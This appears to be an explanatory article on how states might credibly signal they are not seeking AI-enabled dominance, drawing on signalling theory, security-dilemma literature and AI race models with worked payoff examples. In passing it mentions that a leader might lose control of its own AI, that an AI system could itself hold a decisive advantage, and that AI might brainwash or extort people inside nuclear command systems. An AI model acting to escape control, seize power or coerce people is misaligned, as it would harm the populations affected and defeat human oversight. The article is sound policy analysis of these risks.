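# Signals that a state is not pursuing a decisive strategic advantage through AI

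## What a bid for dominance through AI would be, and why rivals fear it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that the state holding it could impose its will on all its rivals and keep that position. Some AI developers, analysts and officials expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to give such a lead to whichever country builds it first, and most of them have the United States or China in mind. If rivals suspect a state of seeking that lead, they may speed up their own programmes, steal its models, or attack its data centers before it grows too strong. The suspected state may therefore want to convince them that it is not seeking dominance, but a state that was seeking it would want to convince them of the same thing.

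### The idea and its later versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The holder of such an advantage has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the book's definition as quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis. The holder could be a state, a company or even an AI system.

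Later writers mostly tightened this definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds duration, so that a state with the advantage gets the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and can keep doing so indefinitely. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, offers a version that military planners could apply, in which a state has the advantage once it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage in return. People who want their country to win an AI race tend to use looser terms. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". Mateusz equates this with Bostrom's term, though on its face it means much less than world domination.

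That gap matters because a state can be far stronger than its opponents and still fail to impose its will. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. The same essay separates four claims that advocates of racing usually treat as one: that such an AI could exist, that the United States could build it soon, that American dominance would be good, and that racing remains the best course once rivals react. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the other three.

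### How AI might confer it

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some people expect the first builder of advanced AI to overpower everyone else. Their reasoning usually begins with automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. While people do most of this research, a lead of a few months tends to stay the same size. Once AI does most of it, the state with the better system also improves its system faster, so its lead grows. People disagree about whether this would happen suddenly or gradually.

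A state must still turn a lead in AI into a lead in power, and one way is through weapons research. Missile submarines, for example, deter attack because enemies cannot find them. OpenAI researchers consider what would happen if, by 2030, AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

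Cyber operations might achieve a similar result without destroying anything. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, think this may be the most plausible way to prevent nuclear retaliation, according to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with them. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from AI-guided strikes, but a cyberattack could still disrupt the networks that link it to the missiles.

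Economic growth is another possible route to dominance. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 article in AI Frontiers, forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading state could then build the forces for a disarming nuclear strike faster than a weaker one could build countermeasures.

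James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), does not think any of this would undo nuclear deterrence. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) He argues that a country that can still destroy a few of the attacker's cities is dangerous to invade or blackmail, however good the attacker's drones are. It can preserve that ability in many ways, such as cutting its command networks off from outside connections, choosing among its plans at random, or smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance. The attacker also cannot rehearse the real strike. Fearon concedes that he has no good answer if AI could brainwash or extort the people inside the command system.

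For two countries with large and well-hidden arsenals, Fearon's case looks stronger than the opposing forecast, since an attacker would have to get nearly everything right on the first attempt. His case is much less reassuring for a country with few or no nuclear weapons. There are also more ordinary reasons to doubt that AI would bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers, and that the leader might lose control of its own AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, task by task, at a cost that made sense.

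Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders expect of it. Leaders who do not believe the arguments above may still act first if they fear that a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible.

### The security dilemma

States can fear each other in this way even when none of them has hostile aims. Jervis (1978) describes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* how many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Those states respond, and all of them may end up worse off.

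Suppose an American company builds a large data center to sell coding tools to businesses. An analyst in Beijing could not tell from the building whether its advanced chips were running those tools, a program that hunts for flaws in Chinese military networks, or one that designs the next generation of AI. China might respond by building its own data center, which would worry Washington. It might also consider preventive action, meaning sabotage or force used now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats strikes on clusters of data centers as plausible where those centers serve military AI.

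Rivals of the United States have plenty to be alarmed by. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), and almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Private ownership does little to reassure them. Patell and Guest cite research in which Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American state power.

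The pattern is much older than AI. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memo about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain should build one because it would be much worse off if only Russia did, whereas if both built, they would waste money but neither would gain on the other. The memo omits the possibility that neither would build.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma is driven mainly by how much a country stands to lose if a rival exploits it. A country with a wide margin of safety can wait to see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the United States had such a margin, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. If countries believe AI could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, they are all in the position the supporters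 described, because the loser might never recover.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice with payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters. As advocates of racing see it, two states that both hold back get 3 each and two that both race get 2 each, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, and in a single round no reassurance could change that. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not achieve domination. Holding back is now as good as racing if the rival also holds back, and one point worse if the rival races, so the choice depends largely on what each side believes about the other.

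### Three doubts in a rival's mind

A government watching a rival's AI programme may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. It may think one is possible but doubt that the rival is on course to get it, or think the rival could get it but doubt that the rival wants to. Patell and Guest use nearly the same division, but their last doubt is whether the United States would want to use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

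Signals that a state is not racing do little to settle whether AI could give any state a decisive advantage, which depends on physics, engineering and military organisation. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, advises the leading country not to oversell what AI will do for its armed forces, but adds that companies seeking investors have a louder voice on the subject than the government. A state has more influence over the evidence about what it is doing and what it wants.

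The progress of a bid for dominance through AI is hard to see from outside. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first nuclear device, American and British aircraft collected the debris on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that an equivalent for AI is unlikely. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, are more optimistic because companies have commercial reasons to announce breakthroughs. That seems right for products, but less obviously so for a system that a company keeps in-house to speed up its own research.

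Rivals can look to official statements for evidence of what a state wants. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by S&P Global, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The drafters may have meant dominance in markets and standards, but a foreign defence ministry has little reason to assume so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts Vice President JD Vance's defensive argument that, in a world of weaponized AI, only American leadership can keep American AI safe. A Chinese official could make the same argument about Chinese AI, though how far China's leaders want dominance is contested.

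Reassurance, meaning action to convince another state that one's aims do not threaten it, does not have to remove these doubts entirely. In a model by Patell and Guest, a rival that starts a preventive conflict loses *c*, and a rival that waits and then falls under the other state's power loses a larger amount, *V*. If the rival puts the chance of that larger loss at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *pV*, so it waits as long as *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. In the model, *p* is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it can exploit its advantage. The same calculation works if *p* is instead the product of the probabilities for all three doubts.

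To illustrate with invented figures, suppose subjugation would be ten times as bad as a preventive conflict. A rival then has reason to strike if it puts the chance of subjugation above 10 percent. If it gives even odds to the advantage being possible, to the other state getting it if so, and to that state wanting it, the combined chance is 12.5 percent. Evidence that lowers just one of those estimates to 40 percent brings the total down to 10 percent, so even a partial signal can be worth sending.

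### Not seeking an advantage and not using one

Patell and Guest study promises about how AI would be used, in which the United States would commit not to threaten other countries' survival even if it gained AI that let it do so easily. They treat forgoing such an advantage as a separate policy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also lists, as a distinct type of assurance, a guarantee that AI development will leave the balance among major states roughly intact.

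A promise about how a state would use a decisive advantage differs mainly in timing from a signal that it isn't seeking one. The state would have to keep the promise only once nobody could punish it for breaking it. States usually hold each other to their word through later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage could do without those. An aggressive state would therefore readily make the promise and later break it. A signal of not seeking the advantage comes earlier, while rivals can still respond if they find it false. It also requires the state to give up more now, in speed, secrecy or business.

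Evidence of how a state would use a lead in AI is not evidence of whether it can gain one, or vice versa. If the United States trained its AI systems to respect foreign sovereignty, China would learn nothing from that about how fast those systems were improving. Nor would a limit on American chips show China what the United States would do with a lead it gained anyway.

### The candidate signals and three tests

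Governments and researchers have several possible signals to consider:

- A state could disclose its AI compute, meaning the hardware and calculation that go into training and running models, or accept a cap on it.
- It could pace the development of frontier AI, which means slowing or staging work on the most capable general-purpose models, or pause that work altogether.
- It could limit automated AI research, so that AI systems do not take over the job of building their successors.
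- It could keep frontier AI under civilian control.
- It could loosen its export controls on advanced chips and let rivals buy more of what they need to keep up.
- It could publish the weights of its models, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run them.

A signal is observable if a rival can check whether it is present without taking the sender's word. It is costly if it would burden a state seeking dominance more than an honest state. A heavy burden is not enough if it would fall equally on both. It also matters whether the burden falls immediately, later, or only if the sender breaks its word. A signal is reversible if the sender can undo it, and how reversible it is depends on how long that takes. If a rival can see the reversal begin, a signal that takes two years to undo gives the rival up to two years to respond.

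A president might declare on television that the country will never seek dominance through AI, but nobody can tell from the speech what the country's laboratories are doing.

A promise not to seek dominance is weak evidence of a state's intentions, because breaking it carries little penalty and a state that plans to break it has the most to gain from being believed. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", statements that require no sacrifice to make. A public pledge is slightly more credible because breaking it would damage the reputation of whoever made it. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. A state that had achieved dominance would also have little need of its reputation abroad.

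A government could reverse its stated aims in an afternoon, or without announcing it. Jervis observed that no government can bind its successors: "Minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power". Foreign audiences know this, and Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, expects them to judge a state by its actions when they conflict with its words. Patell and Guest nevertheless think that officials who state the same aims consistently over time give rivals some evidence, though it is noisy. They also think diplomacy opens channels through which governments can negotiate commitments that are harder to fake.

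## What signalling theory says makes reassurance believable

Promises of restraint are weak evidence because a dishonest state can make them too. Economists have studied the same problem in hiring. Employers cannot see ability directly, and every applicant claims to have it, but a degree may reveal it if studying is harder for less able people.

In a model from the textbook chapter *Signalling*, each worker produces output equal to their ability, and a degree costs them 8 divided by that ability. The degree therefore costs 4 for a worker with an ability of 2 and 1.6 for a worker with an ability of 5. If employers treat a degree as proof of higher ability, it raises pay from 2 to 5. That gain of 3 exceeds the cost only for the more able worker, so only that worker benefits from getting a degree.

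Game theorists call an outcome separating when different types of sender act differently, so an observer can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome, all types act alike and the observer learns nothing. When the senders are states, the two types are usually restrained and aggressive. A signal separates them only if the restrained state gains by sending it and the aggressive state does not. This can hold even if the restrained state gives up little or nothing to send the signal.

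### Trust and risk in Kydd's model

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) worked out when two states that distrust each other could use such signals. In his model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applied the result to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) restates the model with simple payoffs. Two states meet twice, and each time they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 0. A state that cooperates while the other defects gets -1. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting while the other cooperates. For an untrustworthy state, those two payoffs are reversed. Neither state knows whether the other is trustworthy, and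 the first meeting can matter less or more than the second.

With these payoffs, a trustworthy state facing a single meeting will cooperate only if it thinks the other side is at least 50 percent likely to be trustworthy. If it puts that chance at 20 percent, it will defect, and so will a trustworthy partner with the same doubts. Adding an earlier meeting with lower stakes can solve this problem. If the first meeting counts for half as much as the second, a trustworthy state expects a total payoff of 0.2 if it cooperates in the first and 0.1 if it defects, while an untrustworthy state expects 0.1 if it cooperates and 0.2 if it defects. Each state's first move therefore reveals its type, and two trustworthy states can cooperate in the second meeting, where the stakes are higher.

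Trustworthy and untrustworthy states lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only the untrustworthy state gives up something it wanted by not exploiting its partner. Cooperating in the first meeting signals trustworthiness only if the stakes there are neither too low nor too high. If the first meeting counted for a quarter as much as the second, an untrustworthy state would cooperate at first so that it could exploit its partner later. If the two counted equally, even a trustworthy state would not risk cooperating in the first.

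Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that a friendly act can be both safe enough for an honest state and risky enough to deter a dishonest one from imitating it. Kydd answered that some suitable level of stakes exists however low trust falls. The payoffs above support this, but they also show that the suitable range can be narrow. At 20 percent trust, the first meeting must count for between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second. At 10 percent trust, the range is only 20 to 25 percent.

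Governments would struggle to judge the size of the opening step that precisely, especially if they disagreed about what the later meeting was worth. If that meeting were a contest for a decisive strategic advantage, the opening step would have to put a substantial part of that advantage at stake. A joint workshop on AI safety would not do this, so a state seeking dominance could willingly attend.

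*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models successive generations of players who misread each other in private. Hostile senders imitate peaceful ones, and even a small chance that messages leak can lead to lasting peace or lasting conflict between the two sides.

### Four kinds of cost

Much of the theory of costly signals began with threats. According to Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that the United States could make its commitments more believable by tying its own hands.

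*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of signal, sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it does something that is expensive at the time, whatever it does later, such as mobilizing troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later only if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public commitment that voters would punish him for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

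In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does. Two other combinations are possible. The sender incurs an installment cost in the future, whatever it does. The sender incurs a reducible cost at once but can recover part of it by keeping its word.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example from threats | Possible example from AI |
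|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Building a nuclear base on an ally's territory | Fitting data centers with monitoring equipment |
| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining the base | Paying for inspectors year after year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only if the sender breaks its word | A public vow to fight | A public pledge to cap compute |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly | Assets that another country returns if the sender behaves |

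Real signals usually combine several of these. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and warned of months of sacrifice. Quek counts the expected costs and risks of maintaining the blockade as an installment cost. Kennedy also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. That was a reducible cost, since it would have made a war less painful. (In Quek's survey experiments, only reducible costs made a threat more credible even when they were low.)

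A reducible cost is one that a state can recover by doing what it signalled. A state that makes a threat recovers the cost by fighting, but a state offering reassurance would have to recover it by holding back, and there is little precedent for that. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They concede that a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back by force.

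### Why an aggressive state would also pay

Patell and Guest use a game to test whether these costs could show that a state would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B does not. A chooses how large a signal to send. B sees the signal, then either waits or starts a preventive conflict that costs each side *c*. If B waits, A acquires the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *G* to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and is the worst outcome for B.

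They prove by contradiction that a sunk cost cannot separate the two types. Suppose it does, so that a restrained A pays some amount *m* and B leaves it alone, while an aggressive A pays nothing and B attacks. The restrained state ends with -*m*. It would end with -*c* if it didn't pay, so it will pay at most *c*. The aggressive state ends with -*c*. If it also paid *m*, B would mistake it for a restrained state and wait, and it would end with *G* - *m*, which is better than -*c* whenever *m* is below *G* + *c*. Since *m* is at most *c*, the aggressive state would pay too, which contradicts the assumption.

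An aggressive state would therefore accept any cost that a restrained state would accept, so the cost would not separate the two as assumed. If war costs 20 and the prize is worth 100, a restrained state will accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid the war, and an aggressive state will accept up to 120. Installment costs fail in the same way, because A must bear them whether or not it exploits the advantage.

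Tied hands and reducible costs can still keep the peace. If A would lose more than *G* by exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive A leaves it unused. B can then safely wait, even though both types send the same signal and it cannot tell which one it faces. The two types send different signals only in a special case, where the penalty is large enough and an aggressive state would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use, perhaps because it expects B to catch up.

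Patell and Guest doubt that a real penalty could easily be large enough. They describe a power-shift problem, in which AI changes the sender's position so much that today's evidence and incentives are no longer reliable. A fine that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. A state's good behaviour while others can still retaliate is also weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not.

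Reassurance faces a type-shift problem because a state's aims can change. A signal could perfectly reveal the present government's aims and still leave a rival worried about the next one. Even the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

The promises in the game concern what state A would do with a decisive advantage once it had one. A is therefore certain to gain that advantage unless state B attacks first, and none of A's signals can change this. Capping compute or pausing development would change it, by making A less likely to gain the advantage.

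### Why threats are easier to believe

In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists reassurance as one of three ways to avert an attack on a country's AI projects, alongside protecting the projects and threatening retaliation. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states generally find it harder to make believable reassurances than believable threats. The difficulties come from shifts in power, burdens that fall on states that signal honestly, and doubt about which issue is driving a state's behaviour.

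Even a hostile rising state has good reason to look friendly while it is weak, because stronger states could punish it for aggression and it can act later from a better position. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, when it had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, since cooperation kept its economy growing and spared it containment. Threats do not have this problem, because a state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing once it is stronger.

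Honest senders also usually give up more to reassure than to threaten. A leader who really means to fight loses nothing by vowing to do so in public, since only a bluffer will have to back down, and weapons bought to support the threat are useful too. But a state that cuts its forces to reassure a rival becomes more vulnerable to that rival and to third countries, however peaceful it is. Similarly, an arms control agreement is convincing only if it favours the other side, since a hostile state would gladly sign one that favoured itself. Honest states may therefore send only small signals, which dishonest states can easily copy.

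The last difficulty is that a state may care about several issues. A state making a threat wants its opponent to know which issue matters most, because it wants concessions on that issue. A hostile state trying to reassure would rather keep this vague. China's claims in the South China Sea, for instance, might reflect national identity or a wish to control shipping. The United States would worry much more about the shipping, so China has reason to cite national identity either way. Governments could describe a build-up of AI compute as purely commercial for much the same reason.

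Yoder suggests two ways the worried state could make reassurance easier. It could keep up limited containment however the rising state behaves, so that pretending to be friendly brings less reward. It could also withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state does there when unconstrained. Either course would be risky if the region, or the time lost, could decide who became dominant.

### A worked example

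The figures in this example are invented. Dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive state and 0 to a restrained one, and either has a 0.5 chance of reaching it. If the state does not reassure its rival, the rival takes countermeasures that lower the state's payoff by 20 but leave its chance of dominance unchanged. An aggressive state that sends no signal therefore has an expected payoff of (0.5 × 100) - 20 = 30, and a restrained one has an expected payoff of -20.

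The state could try to reassure its rival by spending 10 on something conspicuous and useless. If that worked, an aggressive state would expect a payoff of 50 - 10 = 40 and a restrained one -10. Both would gain by paying, so the payment would not reveal which type the state is, and a sensible rival would ignore it. Spending more would not help, because either type would spend any amount below 20 to avoid a loss of 20 from countermeasures, and neither would spend more than that. If the countermeasures also reduced the chance of dominance, the aggressive state would be willing to spend more than the restrained one.

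Suppose the state can accept a limit on its AI programme that the rival can observe. Accepting the limit costs 10 in lost business and cuts the chance of dominance from 0.5 to 0.1. An aggressive state expects 10 - 10 = 0 if it accepts and 30 if it refuses. A restrained state expects -10 if it accepts and -20 if it refuses. Only the restrained state accepts, so the rival can tell the two types apart.

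| What happens | Aggressive state | Restrained state |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, and the rival takes countermeasures | 30 | -20 |
| The state burns 10, and the rival holds off | 40 | -10 |
| The state accepts the limit, and the rival holds off | 0 | -10 |
| No signal, and the rival goes to war | -20 | -20 |

The lost business costs both types of state the same. The aggressive state also gives up a 0.4 chance of dominance, which it values at 100 and the restrained state does not want. At this cost in lost business, any limit that brought the chance of dominance below 0.4 would separate the two types.

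A limit can also be too harmful for even a restrained state to accept. If it left the state so exposed to third countries that accepting it meant a loss of 25, a restrained state would do better to refuse it and put up with the countermeasures. Neither type would then accept, so the rival could not tell them apart. Yoder describes this problem for honest senders.

The result also depends on what the rival would do without an agreed limit. Suppose its only alternative is a war that gives each side a payoff of -20 and ends any bid for dominance. An aggressive state then gets -20 if it refuses the limit and 0 if it accepts, so it accepts, as a restrained state would. The threat of war makes the rival more likely to get the limit, but the rival learns nothing about the other state's intentions from its consent.

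The limit still makes the rival safer. If the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other state is aggressive, the limit reduces its risk of subjugation from 25 percent to 5 percent. If subjugation is again ten times as bad as war, the rival has reason to fight only when that risk is above 10 percent, so it no longer has one. Even if the rival were certain that the other state was aggressive, the risk would be 10 percent, and it would still gain nothing by attacking.

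### Limits on capacity and the power-shift problem

Limits on capacity can therefore reassure a rival without revealing what the sender wants. They also address the power-shift problem better than penalties do, because they make a state less likely to become dominant, whereas a penalty has to deter it after it has become dominant. Limits also help if the government changes, because an aggressive new leader would have to undo them before seeking dominance.

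Shifts in power can cause war even when every state knows exactly what the others want. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this happens because states cannot bind themselves. A rising state may sincerely offer a generous settlement, but nothing can make it honour the offer once it is stronger.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) analyses a case in which two states divide a territory in each of two periods. If the declining state values the future as much as the present, no offer can satisfy it when the rising state's chance of winning a war will more than double between the periods. For example, if that chance rises from 30 to 70 percent and controlling the whole territory for one period is worth 1, fighting at once gives the declining state a 70 percent chance of holding everything for both periods, which is worth 1.4 minus the cost of war. The best possible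 peace would give it everything in the first period and 0.3 minus the cost of war in the second. The total is 1.3 minus the same cost, so it fights.

In Chadefaux's model, the two states avoid war when they can bargain over the sources of their power as well as the territory. The rising state can give up enough capability in advance that it cannot make extreme demands later. This works however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been, even if neither state has good intentions.

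Chadefaux names third parties, domestic politics and fungibility among the practical obstacles. Fungibility is a problem for AI because the basic version of the model assumes that the resources that win wars bring no other benefit, while AI chips have many other uses. A government that gave up its chips would lose business and research as well as potential weapons. It would also be weaker against countries that had accepted no limit.

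A limit reassures a rival only if the rival can see it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) shows that peace prevails when states can observe each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters any investment that would sharply shift the balance of power. If a state can hide what it is building, it may be tempted to finish before its rivals can respond. Rivals who know this may attack on inconclusive evidence, even if the state has built nothing.

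For AI, a rival would need to know both what the visible systems can do and that there are no hidden ones. Patell and Guest think ruling out hidden systems might require invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of compute across the United States. They also point out that limits on today's systems may not carry over to later ones, which today's systems may help build.

A limit must also last, or the power-shift problem returns. In the version of the example where war is the only alternative, suppose the state might secretly lift the limit and restore its 0.5 chance of dominance before the rival noticed. If the rival still thinks the state is as likely as not to be aggressive, it again has reason to fight once it puts the chance of a secret reversal above one in four. That chance would be much smaller if the state could undo the limit only through years of visible construction.

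## What models of an AI race say about disclosure and the size of the prize

Several researchers have modelled when a state that fears losing an AI race would do better to hold back, and how sure it would need to be that its rival was holding back too.

### When holding back pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a deliberately simple model built for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from managing risk. Exactly one of them then develops AGI and gets *A*, while the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands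 for dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control over the AI.

A country that accelerates alone therefore expects to gain (0.5 - *x*)(*A* - *B*) from its better chance of being first. If this racing gain is larger than *c*, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had. If the gain is smaller than *c*, each country does best by matching the other, so they may both hold back or both accelerate.

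In an invented example, *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so the racing gain is 12. If *c* is 5, a country whose rival holds back expects 77 from accelerating and 70 from holding back, so it prefers to accelerate. If *c* is 20, it expects only 62 from accelerating, so it prefers to hold back. But if the rival accelerates when *c* is 20, the country expects 50 from accelerating and 38 from holding back, so it prefers to accelerate too.

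In this second case, a country needs some confidence in its rival before it will hold back. Under these payoffs, the required confidence equals the racing gain divided by *c*, so it rises with the size of the prize.

| Gap between first and second place | Racing gain | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 30% |
| 60 | 12 | 60% |
| 90 | 18 | 90% |
| 120 | 24 | No level is enough |

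These results depend on the assumption that one accelerating country creates all of the shared danger, so a second adds none by joining in. If a second reckless programme made catastrophe much more likely, a country might hold back even if it knew its rival was racing. The model also gives both countries the same payoffs, which both know. A state that wanted dominance would presumably value *A* more, and might race where a restrained state would not.

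*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which states race despite expecting a net loss, because they fear being beaten. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This conclusion follows if racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But if each country would rather match the other, a pause can work without changing the payoffs, provided each can see that the other has paused.

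Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated version, in which the countries choose each round whether to race or hold back, and earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the ordinary returns are higher when both hold back than when both race. It works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration, and it weakens as AGI gets closer because the countries have fewer future returns to lose. A pacing agreement would therefore be easier to sustain if governments made it early.

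*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeating the game helps in some other models, but here it makes the competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds shared risks that build up over time.

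### Whether rivals should know who is ahead

If restraint depends on detecting acceleration, disclosure could support it. But disclosure also shows a rival how capable the other side is, which may make the rival race harder.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can speed up by neglecting safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the result is a disaster for everyone. A team's enmity measures how much it minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

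Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. The team behind abandons all precautions, because it has nothing to lose. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it led by 0.8, the chance would be 20 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nothing about capabilities, when they know only their own, and when they know everyone's. For two teams with a maximum capability of 2, their equations give these chances of disaster:

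| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 12% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 10% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams will take risks if they are close in capability. The race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability, including its own, but no government could arrange that. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was in this state at the time, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that developers publish test results with each new model.

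In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck. In a decisive race, as the paper defines it, a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 on the paper's scale wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20. In the high-enmity case plotted in the paper, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners gains a state too little to justify the risk, even in a close race.

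A race can become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Disclosure may therefore calm rivals early in a race but provoke them near the end. If more chips now reliably produce better models, the AI race may already be fairly decisive.

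Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in 1957. That October, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own force. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up, but the Soviet government wanted Washington to overestimate Soviet strength.

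The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, demonstrated a real but slight Soviet lead in satellites. President Eisenhower responded by giving new priority to a delayed American project, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are not independent tests of it. National prestige may also explain part of the American reaction to Sputnik.

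Limited evidence suggests that individuals behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs, choosing between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Participants were more likely to take the risky option if their opponent had just done so, and tended to take it when they were behind. These findings came from exploratory analysis after neither of the study's preregistered hypotheses was supported, and the effect of being behind was statistically weak.

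### Showing restraint without showing the score

Disclosure can make a rival both less afraid of domination and more eager to race. Suppose China believes the United States is three years ahead in AI, and credible evidence then shows that the lead is six months. China has less reason to fear being dominated soon, and therefore less reason to take preventive action. But it also learns that it could win, which gives it more reason to spend heavily and neglect safety.

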